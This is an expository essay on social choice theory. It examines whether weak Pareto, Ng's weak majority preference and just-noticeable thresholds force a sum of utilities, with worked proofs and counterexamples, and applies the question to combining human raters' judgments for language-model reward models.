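# Do weak Pareto and finite discrimination force a sum of utilities? Theorems, measurements and reward models

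## The question: raters, thresholds and sums

Companies that train language models hire raters, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The company needs to combine many raters' judgments of many pairs into one ranking, because training will push the model towards answers that rank high. Some pairs are easy to judge, but in others the answers differ by only a clause or a slightly better word, and the rater can only guess or call it a tie. Suppose four raters compare answers x and y. Two of them clearly prefer x. Answer x serves the other two slightly worse than y does, but the difference is too small for them to notice. Should x rank above y?

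Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, contains theorems that bear on this case. In *Bentham or Bergson?*, Ng (1975) assumed that people notice only differences above some threshold, and that a group must prefer one option to another if at least half its members do and none prefer the reverse. From these and some further assumptions, he derived that the group must measure each member's utility in units of that member's own threshold and rank options by the sum, which would put x ahead.

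A weaker premise, the weak Pareto principle, is not enough to prove that a group must rank options by a sum of utilities. Under this principle, a group must follow its members when all of them agree, and several rankings that are not sums also satisfy it. Few people dispute the principle, so nearly everyone would have had to accept a proof based on it alone.

### Why utilities are hard to add

A utility function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economics textbooks treat these numbers as ordinal, meaning that only their order matters and any relabelling that keeps the order represents the same preferences. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences between the numbers also matter, so one can say that a person gains more in going from z to y than from y to x.

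Ranking answers by a sum of utilities requires the sizes of the gaps between each rater's utilities, measured in a unit that all raters share. Suppose one rater assigns a utility of 3 to answer a and 1 to answer b, and a second assigns 1 to a and 2 to b. The totals are 4 for a and 3 for b. Multiplying the second rater's utilities by ten does not change that rater's preferences or the relative sizes of the gaps, but the totals become 13 for a and 21 for b, so b now ranks first.

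The difficulty is comparing one person's gain with another's. William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy*, "I see no means by which such comparison can be accomplished." Narens and Luce (1983) quote the passage as representative of the economists who reject such comparisons.

People often compare how much something matters to different people. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) give the examples of reserved parking for disabled drivers and seats on a crowded bus, where most of us agree that the space or seat matters more to one person than to another. Economists who want to sum utilities usually get the common scale from an added assumption. Some infer each person's utilities from choices between gambles and then normalise them; others posit an impartial observer with preferences of their own about who should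 get what. The threshold approach is an attempt to find the unit in ordinary choices.

### The just perceivable increment

The search for a natural unit is older than the theorems. Jean-Charles de Borda's voting method, which he published in 1784, already used such a unit. As Barnett describes it in *The French Connection*, a candidate gets one point for each last place, two for each next-to-last place and so on, and the highest total wins. Borda called it an "election by order of merit". In his example, 21 voters rank three candidates. Candidate A has the most first places, eight, but comes last on the other thirteen ballots. If one counts how often each candidate beats another on a ballot, A gets 16, B gets 20 and C gets 27. The method treats every step between neighbouring ranks as equally large on every ballot, regardless of how strongly the voter feels about it.

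At about the same time, Jeremy Bentham made the greatest total of happiness the standard for laws and morals, and he mentioned the idea of a smallest perceptible pleasure. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth used that smallest pleasure as a unit. The psychologists Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt had studied the smallest changes in a sensation that a person can notice, and Edgeworth applied their method to pleasure in general.

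He did it in two steps. Within a single person's experience, he took the equality of all just perceivable increments to be "a first principle incapable of proof". Between persons, he added a counting rule by which anyone who enjoys one unit of intensity for one unit of time is to "count for one". Later in the book he declared that such increments can be equated across all pleasures and all persons. He admitted that the counting would be hard ("Atoms of pleasure are not easy to distinguish and discern"), and he defended the step between persons mostly by arguing that systematic morality needs some comparison of this kind. That argument explains why one would want a unit but gives little reason to think that this unit is the right one.

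### Thresholds and semiorders

Limited perception can also make indifference intransitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, names W. E. Armstrong, an economist who wrote on the subject in 1939, as one of the first to argue that indifference is not always transitive. In an example from Ng, you may be indifferent between 2 spoons of sugar in your coffee and 1.9, and between 1.9 and 1.8, but still prefer 2 to 1.8. If indifference were transitive, the first two judgments would rule out the third.

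Armstrong (1951), in *Utility and the theory of welfare*, pointed out that indifference cannot mean equal welfare, since a person can be indifferent between every pair of neighbours in a series and clearly prefer one end to the other. A year later Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed that each person distinguishes only a finite number of levels of satisfaction, and that a group should give a one-level change the same weight whoever experiences it. This led them to a sum of levels. But because their levels are fixed, and a person is indifferent between two options only when both are on the same level, indifference is transitive in their model, which therefore cannot describe the coffee drinker.

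The model that does fit came from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. His own example, as Suzuki reports it, has 401 cups of coffee, with the sugar rising from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker prefers one cube to five but cannot tell any cup from the next. Luce called preferences of this type semiorders. In the simplest version a person has a utility function u and a threshold δ greater than zero, and

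x ≻ y if and only if u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where x ≻ y means that the person prefers x to y. When neither option beats the other by more than δ, the person is indifferent. For Ng's coffee, let u be the number of spoons (up to two) and δ be 0.15. A gap of 0.1 falls short of the threshold and a gap of 0.2 exceeds it, which gives exactly the pattern above. A weak order, the textbook case, is a complete ranking in which both preference and indifference are transitive.

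One can test for a semiorder without knowing u. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed that, for a finite set of options, a suitable u and δ exist exactly when preferences meet three conditions, which Suzuki lists:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
- If w beats x and x beats y, then any further option z loses to w or beats y.

None of the three mentions a number.

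Semiorders are interesting for aggregation because their utilities are almost cardinal. If we start from an option y and improve it until the person just begins to choose the improved option over y, we have moved up one threshold. We can repeat this step until we reach x, counting the thresholds along the way. Argenziano and Gilboa give a case in which x lies between four and five thresholds above y, while y lies between one and two thresholds above z. Every utility function that fits this person's choices with the same δ must agree on those counts. These functions can space options differently within a single threshold, but none can make the gap between y and z larger than the gap between x and y, so we can infer which gap is larger from choices alone.

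Counting thresholds works only if there are enough intermediate options. If a rater compares only two answers and prefers x, we learn that the gap between them exceeds one threshold, but it could be two thresholds or two hundred. Argenziano and Gilboa consider consumer goods, which one can vary almost continuously. A rater who sees a handful of finished answers provides much less information about the size of the gaps.

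Dividing each person's utility by that person's δ sets everyone's threshold to 1, which gives a common unit. In this unit, the first rater's gain of two thresholds exceeds the second rater's loss of one. Argenziano and Gilboa add that this does not by itself require the group to side with the first rater, because a group could consistently give the second rater's thresholds more weight. Equal weights require a further premise, such as Edgeworth's.

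Real judgments are noisier than a semiorder allows. Psychologists therefore usually define the threshold, or just-noticeable difference, as the smallest difference that a person detects in 75% of trials, and a different percentage gives a different threshold. Developers of language models mostly use another description of noisy choice, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater chooses a over b at

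P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The log-odds of choosing a equal its reward minus the other option's reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing a, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, gives 75%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, treats the semiorder and Luce's 1959 choice model, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case, as two theories of imperfect discrimination of utility. Under a semiorder, a utility gap below the threshold never affects choices, however often the comparison is repeated, whereas under Bradley-Terry a gap of 0.1 still means that the better option is chosen 52.5% of the time. About 1,500 repeated comparisons would reduce the margin of error to 2.5 percentage points, the size of that departure from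 an even split. Applying the threshold theorems to raters therefore requires deciding which model describes them more accurately. Whether a reward fitted to many raters at once represents a sum of their utilities is a separate question.

### Unanimity, an unopposed half, an unopposed individual

Three conditions compete for the role of the obvious premise. Weak Pareto applies when everyone prefers x to y, and it then requires the group to rank x above y. Strong Pareto requires the same as soon as at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. Ng's condition, weak majority preference or WMP, lies between them: at least half of the people must prefer x, and nobody may prefer y. (For an odd number s of people, Ng asks that at least (s − 1)/2 prefer x and that at least one other person's utility be no lower in x.)

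The table shows four possible changes from y to x for four raters. Gains and losses are measured in each rater's own thresholds, so a rater notices only those larger than 1.

| Change from y to x | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Sum | Weak Pareto | WMP | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notice a gain | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +4.8 | x above y | x above y | x above y |
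| Two notice a gain, two lose unawares | +1.2 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.6 | no verdict | x above y | x above y |
| One notices a gain, three lose unawares | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.5 | no verdict | no verdict | x above y |
| Three notice a gain, one notices a loss | +3 | +3 | +3 | −1.2 | +7.8 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

Strong Pareto is about as harmless as weak Pareto when perception is perfect, but it leads to contradictions when raters have thresholds. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine that everyone gives one cent to one person. Only the recipient notices a difference, so a group that must follow any unopposed individual has to approve. The same transfer is then made to the next person, and so on. In the table's numbers, if each of the four raters in turn gains 1.2 while the other three lose 0.9, the group must approve every step under strong Pareto. After four steps each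 rater has gained 1.2 once and lost 0.9 three times, a net loss of 1.5 thresholds, so all four prefer the starting point. The group therefore ranks each option above the one before it and the first above the last.

One can repair strong Pareto by applying it to utilities themselves, so that an unnoticed loss counts as a loss, but then it no longer uses thresholds. WMP does not need this repair. If half of the raters gain more than one threshold each and the other half lose at most one each, the sum must rise, so no chain of such steps can return to its starting point.

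So WMP agrees with the sum wherever WMP applies. To *force* the sum, it would also have to exclude the alternatives. The minimum ranks options by the utility of the worst-off rater. The product, used when all utilities are positive, multiplies them and so favours even distributions. Majority rule puts x above y when more raters prefer x than y. The Borda score ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

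The conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting premise. All of these rivals satisfy weak Pareto, with or without thresholds. If every rater noticeably prefers x to y, then x has a higher minimum utility and a higher product of utilities, wins the majority vote unanimously, and wins more of its comparisons than y does.

WMP excludes more rules. Suppose the four raters have utilities of 5, 5, 1 and 1 under y, measured in thresholds. Switching to x gives each rater at 5 a noticeable gain of 1.2 and each rater at 1 an unnoticeable loss of 0.9. WMP requires x, but the minimum falls from 1 to 0.1 and the product from 25 to about 0.4, so both of these rules rank y above x. The Borda score can also violate WMP if the two raters who cannot tell x from y find y, but not x, noticeably better than many other answers. Majority rule always satisfies WMP, but it can produce cycles, as when one rater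 ranks three answers a, b, c, another b, c, a, a third c, a, b, and the fourth cannot tell them apart. A proof that derives the sum from WMP therefore has to assume that the group's ranking is transitive, and it will rely substantially on that assumption.

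## A proof from unopposed majorities: Ng's summation theorem

Economists who follow Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson write a group's welfare as a function of its members' utilities, without specifying which function. Bentham's sum of utilities is one candidate among many. The title of Ng's 1975 paper, *Bentham or Bergson?*, refers to this choice. Ng meant the paper's main result, the summation theorem, to settle it in Bentham's favour.

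Murakami (1981), in *On the Existence of Bentham Social Welfare Function and a Method of Utility Measurement*, reproduces the assumptions and the proof. There are four assumptions about a number W, the welfare of the group:

1. W depends only on the individual utilities V₁, …, Vₙ.
2. W is continuous and differentiable in each of them.
3. W is either quasi-concave or quasi-convex.
4. W obeys WMP.

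The theorem states that W must then be V₁ + … + Vₙ or an increasing function of that sum, which gives the same ranking.

### What the assumptions exclude

Under the first assumption, two options must rank equally if each person's utility is the same in both, even when the options differ in other ways, such as who deserved what, who had a right to what, or how the utilities came about.

Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, defends this by imagining worlds without feelings. In a world that never contains a conscious being, nothing is of moral consequence. Ng thinks the same holds for a world whose inhabitants perceive things but never feel pleasure or pain. He concludes that in a world like ours, everything of moral consequence must matter through its effects on feelings. This last step is the weak one, because fairness might matter only where there are beings who can feel, and still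 not be a feeling. The argument also concerns happiness, whereas the theorem, as Ng notes, concerns utilities that represent preferences. Happiness and preferences differ when people are irrational, concerned for others or ignorant, as when a rater prefers an answer because of a factual mistake.

Continuity means that a tiny change in someone's utility never makes W jump. Ng and Singer (1981) call this a very reasonable assumption in *An Argument for Utilitarianism*, a version of the argument for philosophers. But it excludes some sensible-looking rules, such as one that ranks options by total utility and breaks exact ties in favor of the option whose worst-off member has more. This rule is transitive and satisfies WMP, but no continuous W represents it, because the slightest rise in the total overrides any difference in the worst-off member's utility.

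Differentiability also requires W to have a definite slope in each direction, so that we can define the rate at which the group would trade one person's utility for another's.

The third assumption concerns mixtures. For two people, the utility pair (5, 5) is halfway between (8, 2) and (2, 8). If W is quasi-concave, a point between two others is never worse than the worse of the two. The product and the minimum are both quasi-concave, and the product is 16 at both ends and 25 in the middle. If W is quasi-convex, a point in between is never better than the better of the two. The sum of squares is quasi-convex (for positive utilities), with 68 at the ends and 50 in the middle. Roughly, a quasi-concave W may rank equal distributions higher, and a quasi-convex W may rank unequal ones higher. The sum is 10 at all three points and satisfies both conditions.

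So the assumption leaves open whether a group should care about equality of utilities, but it rules out any W that favours equality in some places and inequality in others. The theorem is false without this assumption.

WMP is the theorem's main moral premise. Ng and Singer expected many people who are not utilitarians to accept it, and even *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism* (1983), a critical reply to their paper, grants that it "does indeed sound acceptable". Murakami's reason is that anyone who accepts either majority rule or strong Pareto must also accept WMP. But strong Pareto, applied to what people notice, contradicts itself once there are thresholds, as the one-cent transfers showed. Majority rule conflicts with the theorem's conclusion, and the four-rater example below shows where.

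The proof also needs two conditions that are not on the list. First, every combination of utilities must be available, or at least enough of them to supply the intermediate options. Second, the group's ties must be transitive, which follows from W being a number, since if W(x) = W(y) and W(y) = W(z), then W(x) = W(z).

### The proof

Utilities are again measured in thresholds, so a gain or loss of exactly 1 goes unnoticed. In a later paper, Ng explains that he works with the largest unnoticed difference because a continuous scale has no smallest noticed difference. For example, a rater who notices a difference of 1.001 would also notice one of 1.0005.

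Take four raters with any utilities at all. Let raters 1 and 2 gain b, slightly more than 1, while raters 3 and 4 lose exactly 1. Half of the raters notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss, so by WMP

W(V₁ + b, V₂ + b, V₃ − 1, V₄ − 1) > W(V₁, V₂, V₃, V₄).

In the mirror case raters 1 and 2 gain exactly 1 and raters 3 and 4 lose b. Now half of the raters prefer the starting point and nobody prefers the change:

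W(V₁ + 1, V₂ + 1, V₃ − b, V₄ − b) < W(V₁, V₂, V₃, V₄).

Let b shrink towards 1. The two changed options approach the same point, at which raters 1 and 2 have gained 1 and raters 3 and 4 have lost 1. By continuity, the first inequality implies that W at this point cannot be below its starting value, and the second implies that it cannot be above. So it is equal:

W(V₁ + 1, V₂ + 1, V₃ − 1, V₄ − 1) = W(V₁, V₂, V₃, V₄).

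Such a change, in which half of the group gains one threshold each and the other half loses one each, is a balanced shift. The argument holds whichever two raters gain and wherever they start, so every balanced shift leaves W unchanged.

Two balanced shifts in a row do something more interesting. Start with all four raters at 5.

| Option | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Who gains in the step to this option |
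|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (start) |
| y | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | raters 1 and 2 |
| z | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | raters 1 and 3 |

From x to z, rater 1 gains two thresholds of utility, rater 4 loses two, and raters 2 and 3 end where they began. Since W(x) = W(y) and W(y) = W(z), W(x) = W(z), so this transfer from rater 4 to rater 1 leaves the group's welfare unchanged. The same construction works for any pair of raters, any starting point and any larger even number of raters. In the second shift for a larger group, rater 1 and everyone in the second half except the last rater gain, and the rest lose.

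With an odd number of people, one person's utility has to stay the same in each step. This is why WMP has an extra clause for odd numbers, which protects one further person from even an unnoticed loss. For example, five raters at 5 can move to (6, 6, 4, 4, 5) and then to (5, 6, 5, 5, 4), which transfers one unit from rater 5 to rater 2 and leaves W unchanged throughout. The clause is necessary because without it, raters in a group of three could take turns gaining 1.2 while the other two lose 0.9, and the group would have to approve each step. Each rater would be 0.6 worse off after every three steps, and after six steps all of them would notice the loss.

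The proof's central equality also depends on the share being exactly one half. If WMP required three of the four raters, one inequality would apply where three gain and one loses, and the other where one gains and three lose. Because these are different points, the two inequalities would not together establish a tie. The section on dropping the assumptions covers other shares.

Availability matters because WMP does not rank x and z directly. Rater 1 notices a gain of two and rater 4 notices a loss of two, so the majority is not unopposed. Only y and the many options near it for which b is slightly more than 1 connect x and z. If a company's raters see only x and z, the company can rank them either way without violating WMP. The same problem arises if utility has a floor, because someone less than one threshold above it cannot lose a full threshold, so some of the shifts can't begin.

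### Where transitivity does the work

No rater notices the step from x to y or from y to z, but raters 1 and 4 both notice the difference between x and z. Their indifference is intransitive, as the whole approach assumes. The proof, however, requires the group's indifference to be transitive. Without that requirement, it shows only that the group is indifferent between x and y and between y and z.

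Suppose the group starts again at (5, 5, 5, 5) and takes six steps. In each step, rater 4 and one partner gain 1.1 while the other two raters lose 1. Raters 1, 2 and 3 each serve as partner twice. WMP requires the group to approve every step, since two raters notice a gain and nobody notices a loss. The steps end at (3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 11.6). If the group's preferences are transitive, it must prefer this outcome to the start, although three of the four raters are now noticeably worse off.

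The sum of utilities also ranks the end above the start, since it rises from 20 to 21.2. Under majority rule, every step wins by two votes to none, but the start beats the end by three votes to one. So a believer in majority rule can fully accept WMP and still reject the theorem, but must then accept a cycle. WMP and transitive strict preference are enough to produce this chain, without continuity.

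Ng and Singer (1983), in *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism: A Reply*, say it is obviously acceptable to assume that a group should have transitive preferences. They argue that all the relevant information about utilities is known, and that anyone who still declines to rank the options consistently can't arrive at utilitarianism, because utilitarianism implies a consistent ranking. That is true, but it shows only that utilitarianism needs the assumption. Someone who doubts utilitarianism may take this as a reason to doubt the assumption too.

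A machine-written abstract of *An argument for utilitarianism: A defence* (Ng and Singer, 1990) gives a better reply, which is that the ties WMP generates are exact. A rater's indifference covers every gap from zero up to a full threshold, and small gaps add up to a large one. But the proof reaches the group's tie between x and y by closing in from both sides, so any further improvement for raters 1 and 2, however small, would make the group prefer y, and the tie hides no gap that could accumulate. This answers the charge that the proof repeats the coffee drinker's mistake at the level of the group. It doesn't remove the discomfort of the six-step chain, where the group's preferences are strict from the beginning.

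### Is addition already in the premise?

Argenziano and Gilboa, who derive a sum from a different axiom, object that WMP comes close to assuming the result it is meant to prove. The axiom counts people and sorts utility differences into those above a threshold and those below it. Ng replies that almost every voting method counts people, and that WMP never adds up the sizes of anyone's gains. Ng is right that WMP adds nothing up in a single comparison. But Argenziano and Gilboa also have a point, because the equal weights come from WMP treating any half of the group like any other half.

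We can check this with a weighted sum for two people, 2V₁ + V₂. Suppose person 2 gains 1.2 and person 1 loses 0.9. Half the group notices a gain and the other half notices nothing, so WMP requires approval, but the weighted sum falls by 0.6. Anyone who thinks person 1's thresholds deserve double weight therefore has to reject WMP from the start, and can't learn from the proof whether thresholds should count equally, which is a question for a later section.

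Argenziano and Gilboa also object that WMP lets a group take from people as long as they don't notice. Suppose one cent moves from the second of two people to the first, and only the first notices. The group must then approve, which Argenziano and Gilboa think involves a feeling of deception. Ng answers that the transfer is desirable if it has no further costs or bad effects, and that Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum would also approve it. He adds that WMP does not support having everyone give a cent to one person, since at least half of the group would have to notice a benefit.

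That last reply holds for one step only. At least half of the raters benefit noticeably at every step of the six-step chain, yet by the end one rater has gone from 5 to 11.6 while each of the others has lost 1.8. A group that accepts WMP and ranks transitively must also accept this kind of concentration when a chain of steps that each meet WMP's conditions leads to it.

### Between the grid points

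So far the proof has shown that W stays the same under certain whole-number transfers. The theorem's claim is much stronger. Any two options with equal totals must rank equally, including (5.3, 4.9, 5.1, 4.7) and (5, 5, 5, 5). Murakami's reproduction gets from the first result to the second in a single line. Since W doesn't change when one person gains two thresholds and another loses two, the group must trade one person's utility for another's at a rate of one to one everywhere. Every slope of W then equals the same constant G, and integrating gives W = G(V₁ + … + Vₙ) + H, where we can set G = 1 and H = 0.

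The first step of that line does not follow. A road can return to the same height every two kilometres and still have hills in between, and knowing its height at the markers tells us nothing about its slope. For two people, consider

W = V₁ + V₂ + 0.05 sin(2πV₁) sin(2πV₂).

With two people, one person is half of the group, so a balanced shift moves one unit from one person to the other. This changes neither the sum nor the two sines, which repeat every unit. The slope of W in each person's utility never falls below about 0.69, so W rises whenever either person gains.

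These two facts guarantee WMP. If person 1 gains more than one threshold and person 2 loses at most one, then both do at least as well as under an exact one-for-one shift, and person 1 does better. The exact shift would have left W where it was, so W must have risen. This function is also smooth, so it meets the first two assumptions as well. But it does not rank by the sum:

| Utilities | Sum | W |
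|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| (0.75, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0.55 |

W goes up and down along a line on which the sum is constant, which the third assumption forbids. The point (0.25, 0.25) lies halfway between (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) and is better than both, so W is not quasi-convex. The point (0.5, 0) lies halfway between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.25) and is worse than both, so W is not quasi-concave either.

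The general argument uses the same idea. Suppose W is quasi-concave, and two options p and q have equal totals but W is higher at p. Applying balanced shifts to p repeatedly, in every combination, gives a regular pattern of points that spreads in every direction across the set of options with that total. W has the same value at all these points as at p. Points far enough out surround q, so q is a mixture of them. When W is quasi-concave, its value at a mixture is at least its lowest value among the points mixed, so W at q must be at least as high as at p, which contradicts the supposition. If W is quasi-convex instead, the points reached from q by balanced shifts surround p, so W can't be higher at p than at q.

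W is therefore constant wherever the total is constant. It also increases with the total, because WMP makes W rise when half of the group gains slightly more than one threshold and the other half loses exactly one. This completes the proof. The proof uses no derivatives, so differentiability is unnecessary. The third assumption, Ng's interpolation assumption, extends the result from the threshold grid to the points between. Argenziano and Gilboa handle those points in another way, which the next section describes.

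With four raters, even some comparisons on the grid depend on the third assumption. Balanced shifts can transfer two units from rater 4 to rater 1, but they can't transfer just one unit and leave everyone else unchanged, because each shift moves all four raters at once. The earlier assumptions don't determine how (6, 5, 5, 4) compares with (5, 5, 5, 5). With five raters, a one-unit transfer follows directly from WMP, as shown above.

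For two people, less of the ranking is at stake than the counterexample might suggest, because WMP and continuity together already imply that W rises with each person's utility, even when the gain is too small to notice. Suppose person 1 gains 0.1 while person 2 stays the same. Moving one unit from person 1 to person 2 in the original option leaves W unchanged. In the move from there to the improved option, person 1 gains 1.1 and person 2 loses exactly 1, so W must rise by WMP.

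An option whose total is higher by at least one threshold must therefore rank higher, with or without the third assumption. For example, (3.4, 1.2) has a total of 4.6, and (0.8, 2.7) has a total of 3.5. Moving two units from person 2 to person 1 turns the second option into (2.8, 0.7) without changing W, and both people do better under (3.4, 1.2) than under (2.8, 0.7). When the lead is at least one threshold, moving some whole number of units always ensures that neither person does worse under the option with the higher total. For four raters, whose shifts are coarser, a lead of four thresholds in total is enough.

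The ranking therefore depends on the interpolation assumption when the totals are close, which may be the normal case for raters. If four raters compare two good answers and each gap is smaller than one threshold, the totals must differ by less than four thresholds, so this general guarantee doesn't apply.

### Which rescalings are allowed

Murakami states the theorem with each Vᵢ as any increasing relabelling of person i's ordinal utility, but objects that this can't be right. Suppose the group's welfare W is a sum in which person 1's term is U₁² and person 2's is U₂³, where U₁ and U₂ are their original utilities. The slopes of W with respect to U₁ and U₂ are 2U₁ and 3U₂². Their ratio varies from point to point, but the proof requires it to be constant. She corrects the theorem by requiring any relabelling to be the same for everyone.

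She is right that the proof doesn't hold under every relabelling, but her condition is not sufficient. If both people's utilities are squared, the slopes are 2U₁ and 2U₂, and their ratio is still not constant. At (2, 1), for example, it is 2. The proof needs a threshold to stay the same length everywhere on the scale and for every person. Squaring prevents this even for one person, since the step from 1 to 2 becomes 3 units long and the step from 5 to 6 becomes 11. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number is harmless, and so is adding a constant to one person's.

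There is another kind of relabelling that keeps all the thresholds intact. Replace each utility u by

f(u) = u + 0.1 sin(2πu).

This function always increases, and f(u + 1) is always f(u) + 1, so a gap exceeds one threshold on the new scale exactly when it does on the old one. Both scales therefore describe the same choices, which fits Argenziano and Gilboa's point that choices do not determine the spacing within a threshold. But while (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0) both add up to 0.5 on the old scale, the first adds up to 0.7 on the new scale and the second still to 0.5. The sum on each scale satisfies WMP and is quasi-concave when measured on that scale, but not when measured on the other.

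So "W is quasi-concave" has no definite meaning until we specify how value is spaced inside a threshold, where people's choices give no evidence about it. Ng does have a notion that goes beyond choices, a person's intrinsic preference, which is the preference they would have with perfect discrimination. Perfect discrimination would determine the order of any two options, however close together, but not by itself the distances between them. The theorem depends on WMP, continuity and transitivity, and off the grid it also depends on a scale that the threshold approach can't supply.

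The threshold itself is also hard to measure. In Murakami's version of the coffee example, the drinker notices a difference of 0.4 spoons of sugar but not one of 0.2. The largest unnoticed difference could be anywhere from 0.2 spoons to just under 0.4, and Murakami notes that Ng doesn't say how to find it. Ng suggests counting thresholds directly for two options that differ in only one respect, then using willingness to pay to extend the measurement to other options.

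Murakami turns this into a procedure. She chooses a reference pair of options that everyone is supposed to find exactly one threshold apart, and divides each person's payments by what that person would pay for the difference between those two options. To show that it works, she applies it to three people whose preferences form a voting cycle: person 1 ranks the options x, y, z, person 2 ranks them z, x, y, and person 3 ranks them y, z, x. The table gives her figures for what each person would pay to keep the option they prefer in a pair, with a minus sign when they prefer the second option.

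| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total with x–y as the unit | Total with y–z as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 2 | 50 | −500 | 1.0 | −0.92 |
| x over z | 10 | −50 | −200 | 3.6 | 0.08 |
| y over z | 8 | −100 | 300 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Murakami uses the difference between x and y as everyone's unit, which replaces the cycle with the ranking x, y, z. The last column uses the difference between y and z instead, and the same payments now put y first and x second. At most one of these pairs can be one threshold apart for all three people, since person 1 would pay four times as much for the second difference as for the first. Any common unit will break the cycle, but the theorem supports only the ranking that uses real thresholds, so someone has to measure those before the theorem can justify the sum.

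## A proof from one person's change at a time: Argenziano and Gilboa

In Ng's proof, half the group gains utility and the other half loses it. Argenziano and Gilboa derive the same sum by changing one person's situation at a time. Their proof doesn't use unopposed majorities, and it allows the group's indifference to be intransitive, as its members' indifference is.

The setting is an economy with any number of people and goods. A bundle lists the quantities that one person consumes, and an allocation gives each person a bundle. Person i's preferences depend only on her own bundle and form a semiorder with utility function uᵢ and threshold δᵢ. The group has a semiorder over allocations, with utility function u₀ and threshold δ₀.

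Argenziano and Gilboa assume that these functions are continuous and that for every bundle there is another that the person finds noticeably better and another that she finds noticeably worse. Utility therefore has no upper or lower bound, so however badly off a person is, her utility can still fall by another threshold.

### Consistency

Take any allocation z and replace only person i's bundle, once with x and once with y. Everyone else keeps what z gives them. Consistency requires that

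the group prefers (x, z) to (y, z) if and only if person i prefers x to y.

Consistency has two halves. The preference half requires the group to follow person i when she prefers one of the bundles, which is hard to dispute when nobody else is affected. The indifference half requires the group to be indifferent whenever she is. Argenziano and Gilboa read the group's indifference as "too close to be worth worrying about", and compare it to rounding a tax return to a whole number. Consistency applies only when one person's bundle changes and the others stay fixed, so it does not directly rank schemes that take an unnoticed cent from each member.

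The indifference half means that the group's preferences cannot be a weak order. Suppose person i is Ng's coffee drinker and only her coffee changes. She is indifferent between 2 and 1.9 spoons of sugar, and between 1.9 and 1.8, but she prefers 2 to 1.8. The group must share all three of these preferences, which no weak order allows. The proof therefore cannot assume, as Ng does, that a group's ties are transitive, so objections to that assumption do not apply here.

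Suppose one person loses 0.9 thresholds and later another 0.9. The group is indifferent to each loss but prefers the starting point to the end, because the total loss of 1.8 thresholds exceeds one. These preferences are not contradictory, since the strict preferences of a semiorder never form a cycle. But a group that accepts every change it is indifferent to can end up with an outcome it would have rejected if offered in a single step.

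When we measure everyone's utility in thresholds and set the group's threshold to 1, the two halves together also force each person's weight in u₀ to be exactly 1. If person 1's gains counted double, a gain of 0.6 for her would raise u₀ by 1.2. The group would then prefer a change that she doesn't notice, which violates the indifference half. If her gains counted half, a gain of 1.2 would raise u₀ by only 0.6. The group would then be indifferent to a change that she does notice, which violates the preference half.

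Argenziano and Gilboa point out that without the indifference half, any weights of at least 1 would do, and so would many rules that are not sums. For two people, one such rule is

u₀ = V₁ + V₂ + the smaller of V₁ and V₂,

which gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If one person gains more than one threshold, V₁ + V₂ rises by more than 1 and the smaller utility doesn't fall, so the group prefers the change, as the preference half requires. But suppose the utilities go from (2, 8) to (3, 8). Person 1 gains exactly one threshold and notices nothing, while u₀ rises from 12 to 14. The indifference half forbids this, and with it the special concern for the worse off.

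The indifference half is therefore more controversial. Someone who wants to give priority to badly off people can agree that the group should follow person 1 when she notices a gain, and still think that a gain she doesn't notice is worth having.

### What one threshold is worth to the group

Argenziano and Gilboa prove that u₀ depends only on the members' utilities, whereas Ng assumed this of the group's welfare. Suppose bundles x and y give person i the same utility, but u₀ is higher when she has y. Then there is some bundle w for her at which u₀ is more than δ₀ below its value at y, but less than δ₀ below its value at x. The group prefers y to w but doesn't prefer x to w. By Consistency, person i must also prefer y to w but not x to w, which is impossible if x and y give her the same utility.

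The comparison with w shows how choices can reveal differences smaller than a threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, an earlier version of the paper, use such comparisons to define exact equality. Two bundles are exactly equal for a person if they beat the same bundles and lose to the same bundles. The coffee drinker can't tell 2 spoons from 1.9, but 2 beats 1.8 and 1.9 doesn't, so the two cups are not exactly equal for her.

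The main step of the proof uses both halves of Consistency. Keep everyone else's bundle fixed and raise person i's utility by exactly δᵢ. She doesn't notice, so the group does not prefer the change, and u₀ has risen by at most δ₀. Now raise her utility by slightly more than δᵢ. She notices, so the group prefers the change, and u₀ has risen by more than δ₀. Let the excess shrink to zero. By continuity, a gain of exactly δᵢ must raise u₀ by at least δ₀. Since it also raises u₀ by at most δ₀,

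u₀ after person i gains δᵢ = u₀ before + δ₀.

Ng's proof closes in on a point from two sides in the same way, but its result is a tie between two options rather than a unit of measurement. The argument here doesn't depend on what the others have or on how well off person i already is, so a threshold is worth δ₀ to the group whoever gains it and wherever they start.

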